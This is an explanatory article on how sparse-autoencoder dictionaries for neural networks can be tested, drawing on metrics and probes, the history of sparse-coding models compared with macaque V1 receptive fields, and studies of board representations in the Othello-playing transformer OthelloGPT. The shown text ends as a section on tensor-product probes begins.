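# Testing learned dictionaries on board-game models and compiled transformers

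## What a dictionary is, and what it can be checked against

Researchers use dictionary learning to break a neural network's internal activity into pieces that people can examine one at a time. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number in a list seldom has a meaning of its own. A dictionary is a learned set of directions such that a weighted sum of a few of them comes close to any activation the network produces. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something specific, such as the text being in Arabic script or, in a network that predicts chess moves, a knight being on f3.

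It is hard to tell whether a dictionary fulfils that hope, because nobody has a list of the right directions for a language model. Researchers have therefore turned to networks they know more about. Some are small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) trained to predict moves in chess or Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Others are transformers whose weights come from a written program instead of training.

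### Activations, features and superposition

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are word fragments in a typical language model and single moves in an Othello model. At each token's position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads the vector through a linear map, computes an output and adds it back. After the last layer, another linear map turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. The chess and Othello networks studied in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) have eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers.

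Researchers look for meaningful directions in the residual stream because its individual entries have no special status. Rotating the whole vector, and rotating the matrices that read and write it to match, would leave the network's outputs unchanged.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers several stricter definitions and tentatively settles on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote one neuron. The definition is meant to count "cat" and "car" as features and "cat plus car" as a mixture. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada",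 where the sum might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five along directions that form a pentagon.

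The overlap causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. This does little harm when few features are active at once, since a network can filter out small readings. When many are active, the readings add up, and different combinations of features can produce the same vector. Superposition would also explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

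### The sparse autoencoder

Undoing superposition means recovering a long list of feature strengths from a shorter vector, which is possible only because most of the strengths are zero. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the network under study. Each unit of the SAE is called a latent and has its own direction and an activation on each input. Much of the literature also calls these units features, but it is best to keep the two terms separate because a latent may not match anything the network under study represents.

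The encoder turns an activation $x$ into latent activations $f(x)$, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the latents' directions, so the decoder simply adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant vector $b_d$. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

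$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty: the sum of all latent activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. The columns of $W_d$ have length 1, because otherwise training could escape the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer.

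As an invented example, take an activation of two numbers, $x = (3, 4)$, and three latents with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Let the encoder weights equal these directions, let $b_d$ be zero, and let the encoder biases be −4.5, −4.5 and −0.1. Taking the dot product of $x$ with each direction gives 3, 4 and 5. Adding the biases gives −1.5, −0.5 and 4.9, and ReLU turns these into 0, 0 and 4.9. The decoder returns 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92). The squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.98 and the loss is 0.99.

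The autoencoder has many variants. A TopK autoencoder, for instance, has no penalty term and keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations on each input. Stronger algorithms exist for the same mathematical problem, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of activations and partly because they worried that a stronger method might extract features the network itself cannot access.

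### Why L0 and loss recovered do not settle the matter

Two numbers usually accompany a dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input; in the example above it is 1. Loss recovered measures how much of the network's prediction quality survives when the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ takes the place of $x$ and the remaining layers run as usual:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

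Each $H$ is the network's average error (cross-entropy) in predicting the next token. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the error of the untouched network, $H^*$ is the error when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the error when zeros replace it. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0, the dictionary recovers (2.2 − 6.0) / (2.0 − 6.0) = 0.95 of the loss.

A low L0 and a loss recovered near 1 are desirable, but a useless dictionary can have both. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of an infinitely wide autoencoder with an L0 of 1, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by holding a separate latent for each one, without explaining any of them.

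Less extreme failures come from the training loss. Suppose the network in the invented example has two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), active at strengths 3 and 4. The latent along (0.6, 0.8) is then a "cat plus car" mixture. The lowest loss a dictionary can reach on this input with the two correct latents is 1.38, at activations of 2.9 and 3.9. The mixture has a loss of 0.99 and needs only one active latent. If the two features often occur together in these proportions, training will favour the mixture.

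Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated the effect on vectors they built from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. They limited an autoencoder to an L0 of 5 and compared it with a dictionary that held the correct directions under the same limit. The autoencoder blended features that tend to occur together, yet its mean squared error was lower, at 2.73 against 4.88 for the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the correct directions, but nobody knows the true L0 for a language model.

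The correct L0 is not always enough either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) matched the L0 to its true value but packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with some features common and most rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the vectors. The TopK type recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. These two experiments measured reconstruction error rather than loss recovered, because the vectors did not come from a network whose predictions could be tested. They undermine the inference from good reconstruction to correct latents, which people may also draw from high loss recovered.

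The fidelity figures have a further weakness in real language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that in some models nearly all the variance lies along a single direction. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. They also trained several dictionaries on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, changing only the random starting point. Of the 50 latents whose removal damaged the predictions most, 47 on average had no counterpart in another run, which is evidence against the idea that each run had found the network's own features. Handling the dominant direction separately raised the share of those latents with a counterpart to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, but the share across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%.

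Other scores for language-model dictionaries also lack anything firm to calibrate against. Chanin (2026) audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised against using two. At some settings, both of those scores got worse as dictionary training continued.

### Probes and classification scores

When labels are available, a more direct check is possible. The traditional tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labels to read one property from activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it. The probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $g$ turns the result into a probability, for instance that a knight is on f3. A dictionary's latents are learned without labels, so if one of them tracks whether a knight is on f3, the dictionary has found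 that property on its own.

A probe can test only for a property that the researcher chose beforehand, as the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that the network may not depend on it. A complex enough probe can even itself compute any property that the input determines, which is why *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for control experiments. Restricting the probe to a linear map reduces this risk.

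Probes and latents can share the same scores. Suppose that a researcher checks one latent on 1,000 chess positions, 100 of which have a knight on f3:

| | Knight on f3 | No knight on f3 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 60 | 20 |
| Latent inactive | 40 | 880 |

Precision is the share of the latent's activations that are correct, here 60 of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the knights that the latent fires on, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67, and it is high only if both precision and recall are high. Accuracy would be 94%, which overstates how well the latent does, because a latent that never fired would get 90%.

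AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen position with the knight has a higher activation than a randomly chosen position without it, with ties counting half. Chance performance is 0.5. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. If the latent is only on or off, the position with the knight has the higher activation in 60 × 880 = 52,800 pairs and ties in 36,400, so the AUROC is (52,800 + 18,200) / 90,000, or 0.79. AUROC can change little even when precision falls sharply. With 60 false alarms instead of 20, precision would drop from 0.75 to 0.50, but AUROC would drop only from 0.79 to 0.77.

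Real latents have graded activations, so their precision and recall depend on the threshold the researcher chooses for "active". Bricken and colleagues give an example from a small language model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens on which one latent fired. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. Its recall was worse because it did not fire on some instances of the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired instead.

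On board games, where code can label every position, such scores reveal differences that L0 and loss recovered do not. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of two sizes, 4,096 and 8,192 latents, on the same networks. The two sizes did equally well on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger dictionaries scored higher on coverage. Coverage is computed by finding the F1 score of the best single latent for each of many facts about the board, then averaging those scores.

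### World state, representation and mechanism

The labels in such a test describe the board, not the network. "Ground truth" can refer to the state of the world that the input describes, what the network's activations represent, or how its weights compute the output.

A network that receives two digits and answers whether their sum is even need not represent the sum. For the digits 3 and 5, the state of the world includes the fact that the sum is 8, but the activations may hold only the facts that each digit is odd, which is enough for the answer. Knowing this would still not reveal the mechanism, since the weights might compare the two digits or count the odd ones. If the activations don't hold the sum, a perfect dictionary would have no latent for "the sum is 8", and scoring it against the sums would penalize it for omitting something the network never represented.

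Each kind of knowledge needs different evidence. Code can compute the state of the world from the input without examining the network. To study the representation, researchers use probes, controls and interventions. One control is a network with random weights. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rebuild Othello boards from dictionary latents and got an F1 score of at most 0.08 for such a network, against 0.95 for the trained one. The same rules determined the boards for both networks, so the difference comes from what training put into the activations. An intervention tests whether the network uses what it represents. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic-script latent from the activations, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. They ran this test because a dictionary learns only from activations, so its latents could reflect patterns in the data that don't affect what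 the network does. The mechanism is the hardest to establish because it requires explaining the weights.

For a game model, code can compute the exact board state, but researchers must infer the model's representation and mechanism by experiment. For a compiled transformer, such as one built by the compiler Tracr, researchers know all three, because the source program determines which quantities the activations hold and how the weights compute them from the input.

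## Recorded neurons as the check on theories of image coding

In the 1990s, neuroscientists learned dictionaries for photographs much as researchers now learn them for network activations. They wanted to find the principle by which the brain encodes images, and they could compare their results with recordings from living cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes.

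A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark in the visual field that drives it. Simple cells, a class of V1 neuron, behave largely like linear filters. A simple cell's response is roughly a weighted sum of the brightness at each point, and its receptive field is a map of the weights. Typically a strip of positive weights lies beside a strip of negative ones, so an edge at the right place and angle excites the cell. Such fields are localised (they cover a small part of the visual field), oriented (the angle of the edge matters) and bandpass (the cell responds to stripes within a limited range of widths).

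### Learning a sparse code for photographs

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether sparseness could account for all three properties. They treated a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns, called basis functions:

$$I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness at a point. The basis functions $\phi_i$ stay the same for every patch, and the coefficients $a_i$ change from patch to patch. The basis functions thus form a dictionary, and the coefficients correspond to latent activations. Learning minimises

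$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $S$ is a penalty on activity. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, $-e^{-x^2}$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $|x|$, with similar results. The last of these is the penalty in a standard sparse autoencoder. Their method has no encoder, however. For each patch, the algorithm searches for the coefficients that minimise $E$. It then adjusts the basis functions to lower the average of $E$ over many patches.

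The penalty favours sparse codes. Suppose that two coefficients could describe a patch as either (1, 0) or (0.71, 0.71), which have the same length as vectors. With $\sigma = 1$, the logarithmic penalty is log 2, or 0.69, for the first code and 2 × log 1.5, or 0.81, for the second. If both reconstruct the patch equally well, the algorithm will produce the first.

Earlier attempts relied on weaker statistics. Principal components analysis uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels to find perpendicular patterns that capture as much of the variance as possible. These patterns spread over the whole patch, and most do not resemble any known receptive field in the cortex. Scrambling the phases of the images destroys their edges but leaves the principal components looking identical. Olshausen and Field concluded that the method misses the structure that lines and edges create.

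They first checked their algorithm on images assembled from known parts: single pixels, gratings, or overlapping striped patches that fade towards their borders. It recovered the parts in all three cases. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly tested autoencoders on vectors built from known features. Recovering known parts shows that the algorithm can find sparse structure when the data contain it, but does not show whether the cortex does anything similar.

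For the main experiment, Olshausen and Field cut 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They first filtered the photographs, because the squared error would otherwise give most weight to coarse structure. A set of 192 basis functions started from random values and stabilised after about 400,000 patch presentations. The vast majority were localised, and they were oriented and selective for different scales, although no term in the cost function refers to edges, orientations or neurons.

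Olshausen and Field compared their basis functions with real cells by appearance and by two averages. The basis functions had a mean bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), against about 1.5 for simple cells, and were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2 for the cells. Olshausen and Field considered these values reasonably similar. They left open how to explain sensitivity to the direction of motion and the strongly nonlinear responses of neurons at later stages of the visual pathway.

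### Comparing whole distributions

Very different populations can have similar averages, so two years later van Hateren and van der Schaaf compared histograms in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for linear filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. On natural images, their algorithm favoured filters whose outputs are usually near zero and occasionally large, so it is closely related to sparse coding.

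They took 4,212 photographs in woods, open landscapes and towns, and ran the algorithm on 120,000 patches at a time. The cell data came from recordings in macaque monkeys that other laboratories published in 1982 and 1988. For each property, a chi-squared test gave the probability $p$ of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the filters and the cells had the same distribution, so a very small $p$ counts against the model.

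| Property | $p$ | Adjustment or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Range of stripe widths a field responds to | above 0.26 | none |
| Range of orientations it responds to | above 0.18 | none |
| Length | above 0.68 | rescaled, so only the shape of the distribution counts |
| Ratio of length to width | above 0.47 | the cells' full width estimated from the central strip |
| Preferred spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are) | below 0.001 | no positioning of the curve gives a match |

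The four high values are weaker evidence than they may seem, because failing to find a difference between two distributions does not show that they are the same. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf also used generous error bars, which made a mismatch harder to detect. Their filters varied with the photographs, so that a set showing mostly grass and reeds by the water gave rather different filters from a set taken inside a wood, and they used this variation as the model's margin of error.

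The ICA filters still did not match simple cells in preferred spatial frequency. Different simple cells prefer stripes of widely varying fineness, whereas the filters clustered near the finest scale the pixel grid allowed. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought the most likely remedy was to include time. In a preliminary analysis of video, they found many filters for coarse patterns, associated with fast motion.

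### The shapes that the models missed

Physiologists had few direct measurements of the two-dimensional shape of receptive fields in monkeys before Ringach (2002) published *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*. He showed anaesthetised macaques a rapid sequence of gratings with different orientations, stripe widths and positions. He then reconstructed each neuron's receptive field as a map of weights by correlating its spikes with the gratings that preceded them. Small eye movements would have blurred the maps, so he kept only 70 of 107 measurements.

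He then fitted each map with a Gabor function, which multiplies a wave by a bell-shaped envelope:

$$h(x', y') = A \exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x' + \phi)$$

The coordinates $x'$ and $y'$ run across and along the strips. $A$ is the amplitude, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the width and length of the envelope, $f$ is the frequency of the wave and $\phi$ its phase. Ringach summarised the shape of each field with two numbers:

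$$n_x = \sigma_x f, \qquad n_y = \sigma_y f$$

$n_x$ and $n_y$ are the width and length of the envelope, measured in cycles of the wave. For $\phi = 0$ and $n_x = 0.2$, the envelope has fallen to about 4% of its peak half a cycle from the centre, where the wave is most negative. The field is then practically a single strip, or a round blob if $n_y$ is also small. At $n_x = 0.5$, the envelope is still at about 61% there, so clear strips of the opposite sign flank the central one. Doubling the size of a field while halving its frequency changes neither $n_x$ nor $n_y$. Ringach's comparison therefore ignored absolute scale, the property on which the ICA filters had failed in 1998.

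The models did not match the data even with that allowance. In a plot of $n_y$ against $n_x$, the cells lay roughly along a curve, from blobs near the origin to elongated fields with several strips. The ICA filters clustered in one part of the plot because they were nearly identical except in position, angle and size. The sparse coding fields were more varied, but the vast majority had too many strips, as did the ICA filters. Neither method produced a significant number of blobs, which are common in all layers of macaque V1.

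The ICA filters came from van Hateren and colleagues. Filters of this kind had matched four histograms, but they failed when Ringach considered width and length together and measured the cells' shapes directly. In their early runs, van Hateren and van der Schaaf had obtained some filters without an orientation, about 30% of the total, and excluded them as artefacts of the pixel grid. They may have been right, since these filters covered only a few pixels, but a comparison restricted to oriented filters could not reveal that the model lacked blobs.

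Ringach also found, unexpectedly, that many fields were either nearly symmetric, like a blob or a central strip with equal flanks, or nearly antisymmetric, with a positive strip beside a matching negative one. Fields from sparse coding tended to be antisymmetric, as did those of the cells most sharply tuned to orientation and stripe width.

He thought it premature to reject the principles behind the models. The models' output depends on the choice of photographs, how they are filtered and the optimisation algorithm, and nobody had explored these choices thoroughly. Squared error might also be the wrong measure of how well a code preserves an image, or simple cells might not serve to represent the full image. He put the data online as a benchmark for later theories.

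### Changing the sparsity rule

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the mismatch to the definition of sparseness. The penalties that Olshausen and Field had used keep activity low on average but allow many units to be slightly active. Rehn and Sommer called this soft sparseness. They proposed hard sparseness, which limits the number of active units. Their objective was

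$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \theta \sum_i f(b_i)$$

where $x$ is the image patch, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $b_i$ the activity of unit $i$. For soft sparseness, $f$ is a smooth function such as the logarithmic penalty. For hard sparseness, $f$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not, so the sum is the number of active units.

The hard rule removes weak activity altogether. When the basis functions have length 1, a unit with activity $a$ can reduce the error term by at most $a^2/2$, while using the unit adds a penalty of $\theta$ whatever its strength. Using it therefore lowers the total only if $|a|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\theta}$, which is 0.79 at the setting they chose, $\theta = 0.31$. Their histogram of activities had a gap around zero of about the expected size. Finding the best set of active units is a difficult combinatorial problem, so they built a network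 that solves it approximately. The TopK autoencoder limits the same quantity, the number of active latents.

Rehn and Sommer trained both kinds of model on natural images and compared them with 146 recorded cells that Ringach had provided. The model with soft sparseness again produced mostly edge detectors. The model with hard sparseness also produced blobs and fields with many strips, and the spread of its fields' widths and lengths closely matched that of the cells, but it exaggerated the clustering into symmetric and antisymmetric fields. Rehn and Sommer attributed the greater variety to the small number of units that code each patch, so that each unit learns from a small, tightly selected sample of patches.

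However, the agreement came partly from tuning. Rehn and Sommer tried values of $\theta$ across several orders of magnitude and kept, for each model, the value whose receptive fields best matched the recordings. The soft model still failed after the same tuning, so the ranking of the two models is more convincing than the closeness of the better fit. Spot checks suggested that fine adjustments of $\theta$ made little difference.

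It is less clear that hard sparseness is necessary. Both of Rehn and Sommer's models had three times as many units as pixels, so size cannot explain the difference between them. But *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) cited earlier work in which a soft penalty gave the same qualitative variety of receptive-field shapes once there were four times as many units as pixels. A larger dictionary might therefore achieve what Rehn and Sommer achieved by changing the penalty, though nobody had compared those fields quantitatively with recordings.

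Zylberberg and colleagues were concerned with a different weakness. In the earlier models, changing one connection required information about the activity and connections of every other unit, which a real synapse is unlikely to have. Their network, SAILnet, consists of units that emit discrete spikes and learn only from locally available quantities:

$$\Delta Q_{ik} = \beta\, n_i (X_k - n_i Q_{ik}), \quad \Delta W_{im} = \alpha\,(n_i n_m - p^2), \quad \Delta \theta_i = \gamma\,(n_i - p)$$

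$X_k$ is the brightness of pixel $k$, and $n_i$ is the number of spikes unit $i$ fires in response to a patch. $Q_{ik}$ is the strength of the connection from pixel $k$ to unit $i$, which grows if the pixel is bright when the unit fires. $W_{im}$ is the inhibition between units $i$ and $m$, which grows if they fire together more often than independent units would. The threshold $\theta_i$ rises if unit $i$ fires more often than the target rate $p$ and falls if it fires less often. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the speed of learning.

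With $p$ at 0.05 spikes per patch for each of 1,536 units, the target is about 77 spikes across the whole network. Because spikes come in whole numbers, a low firing rate means that few units are active at once, which is again a form of hard sparseness. Zylberberg and colleagues trained the network on patches from Olshausen and Field's photographs, with six units for every pixel. It produced small unoriented fields, localised oriented ones and elongated edge detectors, covering the same range of shapes as Ringach's macaque data. They also reported that the strengths of the inhibitory connections in the trained network followed a lognormal distribution. Physiologists had not yet measured this distribution, so measurements in V1 could still contradict the model even though the receptive fields agree.

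### How much of the visual cortex the comparison covers

The recorded cells are a selected group. Electrodes pick up neurons with large electrical spikes more readily than others. Ringach kept only the simple cells he recorded, and left out those whose receptive fields shifted in phase during the response, which were usually sensitive to the direction of motion. Zylberberg and colleagues, like Rehn and Sommer before them, compared only fields that a Gabor function could sensibly describe. None of these comparisons included colour. As late as 2021, De and Horwitz wrote in *Spatial receptive field structure of double-opponent cells in macaque V1* that it was unclear which visual features one class of colour-sensitive V1 neurons represents.

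A receptive-field map is also only a linear summary, giving the weights with which a cell adds up light. Ringach's analysis used the map at a single delay after the stimulus. Simple cells adapt to contrast and adjust their responses to the overall contrast of the image, and van Hateren and van der Schaaf acknowledged that their linear model ignored both effects. The comparison excludes complex cells, another large class in V1, because they respond to an edge in much the same way wherever it lies within their field.

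Predicting the responses of individual neurons is a more demanding test. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compared neural networks that predict the activity of macaque V1 neurons. Networks that began with filters from sparse coding did much better than those that began with standard Gabor filters, especially for neurons selective for complex patterns. This supports sparse coding with evidence beyond the shapes of receptive fields. It also suggests that a Gabor fit leaves out details that affect how some neurons respond.

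Olshausen and Field estimated in a 2005 review that about 85% of what V1 does remained unexplained. They reasoned that physiologists had characterised roughly 40% of its neurons, and that models explained 30–40% of the variance in those neurons' responses under natural conditions. Multiplying the two gives 12–16% explained. Both inputs are rough judgements, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It still shows how a theory could reproduce every receptive field in Ringach's plot and account for only a small part of V1's activity.

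More than one theory can agree with the recordings. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) shows mathematically that sparse coding, ICA and several models of learning in neural circuits are all forms of the same kind of rule, in which a connection changes according to its input and a nonlinear function of the unit's output. A broad class of such rules produces oriented receptive fields from natural images. The oriented fields that emerged in 1996 were therefore weaker evidence for sparseness in particular than they seemed at the time.

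### What made the recordings a useful benchmark

Despite these limits, the recordings served as an external benchmark, and four properties explain why.

1. Physiologists gathered the data independently of the models. The measurements that van Hateren and van der Schaaf used were up to 16 years old, and the models learned from photographs without access to any neuron. Some of this independence is lost once a modeller uses the recordings to choose a setting, as Rehn and Sommer did with $\theta$.

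2. The data described the system that the theory was about. A low reconstruction error shows that a code preserves images, which many codes can do. The receptive fields of V1 neurons are evidence of how the cortex itself represents them.

3. Modellers could compare whole distributions. The averages of 1996 looked acceptable, and most of the separate histograms of 1998 matched. The missing blobs became visible only when Ringach plotted the width and length of every field together.

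4. The data could count against a model. ICA failed on preferred spatial frequency, and both ICA and the original sparse coding failed on shape. The second failure led Rehn and Sommer to replace the penalty, and they could test the new version on the same kind of measurements that had exposed the problem.

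## What the Othello network represents

Recordings from the visual cortex describe the system under study, but an Othello board describes only the game. Researchers can therefore use the board to check a dictionary only if the network represents it, and the check is fair only if the network stores the board in the form they assume. They have studied whether both conditions hold in a transformer called OthelloGPT.

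### A network trained on moves alone

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move from the moves so far. Because the moves are random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and illegal moves none. The model has eight layers, eight attention heads in each layer, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre. The input contains no colours or rules,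 and nothing in it indicates that C4 lies below B4.

The input leaves out much of what happens on the board, even in the first two moves of a game. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4 (the letters stand for rows). If black plays C5 and white replies C4, the disc on D4 turns white because it now lies between white discs on C4 and E4. The input is only "C5, C4", and the vocabulary has no token for D4.

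On games outside the training set, the network's most probable move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that excluded every game opening with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. This version's error rate on the full test set was 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the performance.

### Reading and editing the board

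To find out whether the activations contain the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes failed. They misclassified at least 20.4% of the squares, hardly better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then gave the probes a hidden layer:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\,x)\big)$$

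Here $x$ is the activation, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and softmax turns three scores into three probabilities. The error fell to 1.7% in the best layer. The hidden layer cannot have computed the board state on its own, because the error never fell below 25.4% on the network with random weights.

They next tested whether the network uses this information. They picked a square, chose a new state for it, and adjusted the activation until the probe reported the altered board $B'$:

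$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's error with respect to the altered board, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit in successive layers, because later layers would otherwise recover the original board from information the first edit had not changed. If the network relies on the board, its predictions should change to the legal moves on $B'$.

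The score counts illegal moves among the top $N$ predictions plus legal moves missing from them, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on $B'$. For example, if the top eight predictions include seven of the eight legal moves, the missing move and the illegal one in its place count as two errors. Over 1,000 test positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited one. Since errors come in pairs, the edited network made errors on at most 6% of positions. In a second set of 1,000, the altered boards could not arise in legal play, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Such boards never appeared in training, so the edits are very unlikely to have worked by triggering memorized positions.

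These experiments justify using the board state as a source of labels. They also seemed to imply that a dictionary would not find the board state, because a latent is a single direction and linear probes had failed to decode it.

### Mine and theirs instead of black and white

That obstacle disappeared once Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They classified each square as "mine" (occupied by the player to move), "theirs" or "empty":

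| Labels | Type of probe | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 75.0% |
| black, white, empty | nonlinear | 98.7% |
| mine, theirs, empty | linear | 99.6% |

The choice of labels matters because a linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and who is to move. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let $t$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when $m = t$. A linear probe computes a score $am + bt + c$, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be positive. The scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, but a probe with a hidden layer can combine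 $m$ and $t$ to get the colour.

Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which suggests the same format.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream at each layer, without searching for a suitable change. Reversing a disc's colour this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and emptying a square reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. So the network's predictions depend on these directions, or on something that changes with them.

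Even a perfect dictionary would not have contained a latent for "D4 is black", though a researcher checking a dictionary in 2022 would probably have looked for one.

The format does not seem to require a large network. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained versions of the network with one to eight layers. The smallest, with a single attention head, played legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes on the first layer did about equally well whether the network had one, four or eight layers.

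The network also has directions for properties other than the state of each square. Linear probes could tell which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of up to 0.97. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just changed colour, the predictions moved towards those for a board where it had not. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. A latent for "the last move flipped D4" would therefore be a correct discovery, although even a correctly labelled list of square states doesn't include it.

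The network does not always compute the full board before the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found that the legal moves were all correct at an earlier layer than the board was. The pattern persisted when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares are legal moves, so simpler cues might be enough, such as which squares are empty and what surrounds them. Edits to the board representation still worked in this half of the game, leaving 0.11 errors against 1.99. This suggests that the network uses both the board and such shortcuts, and a dictionary could pick up either.

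### Squares and colours as shared parts

Three possible states for each of 64 squares give 192 probe directions. A plain list of these directions doesn't show that "D4 is mine" and "D4 is empty" share a square, or that "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine" share a state. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether all 192 could be built from a smaller set of shared parts.

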